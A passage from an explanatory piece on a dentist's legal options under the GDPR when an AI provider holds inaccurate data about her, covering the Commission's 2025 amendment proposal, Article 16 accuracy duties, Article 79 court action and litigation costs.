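In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. PPC Land says they were partly meant to clarify that companies can rely on "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training AI. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. The clarification would address one of the questions in the Italian case, but it would do little to help the dentist, because a company that trains its model lawfully still has a separate duty to keep personal data accurate, and the proposal didn't rewrite Article 16.

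She could also sue under Article 79 in her own country's courts, even if the provider's European base is in Ireland, so she wouldn't have to wait for the DPC. The two publishers in Munich got their ruling less than four months after they first notified Google, but they are companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect, so their case doesn't show how quickly a court would decide hers. A complaint to a regulator is free, but to sue she would need a lawyer, and in many European countries she might have to pay the provider's legal costs if she lost.
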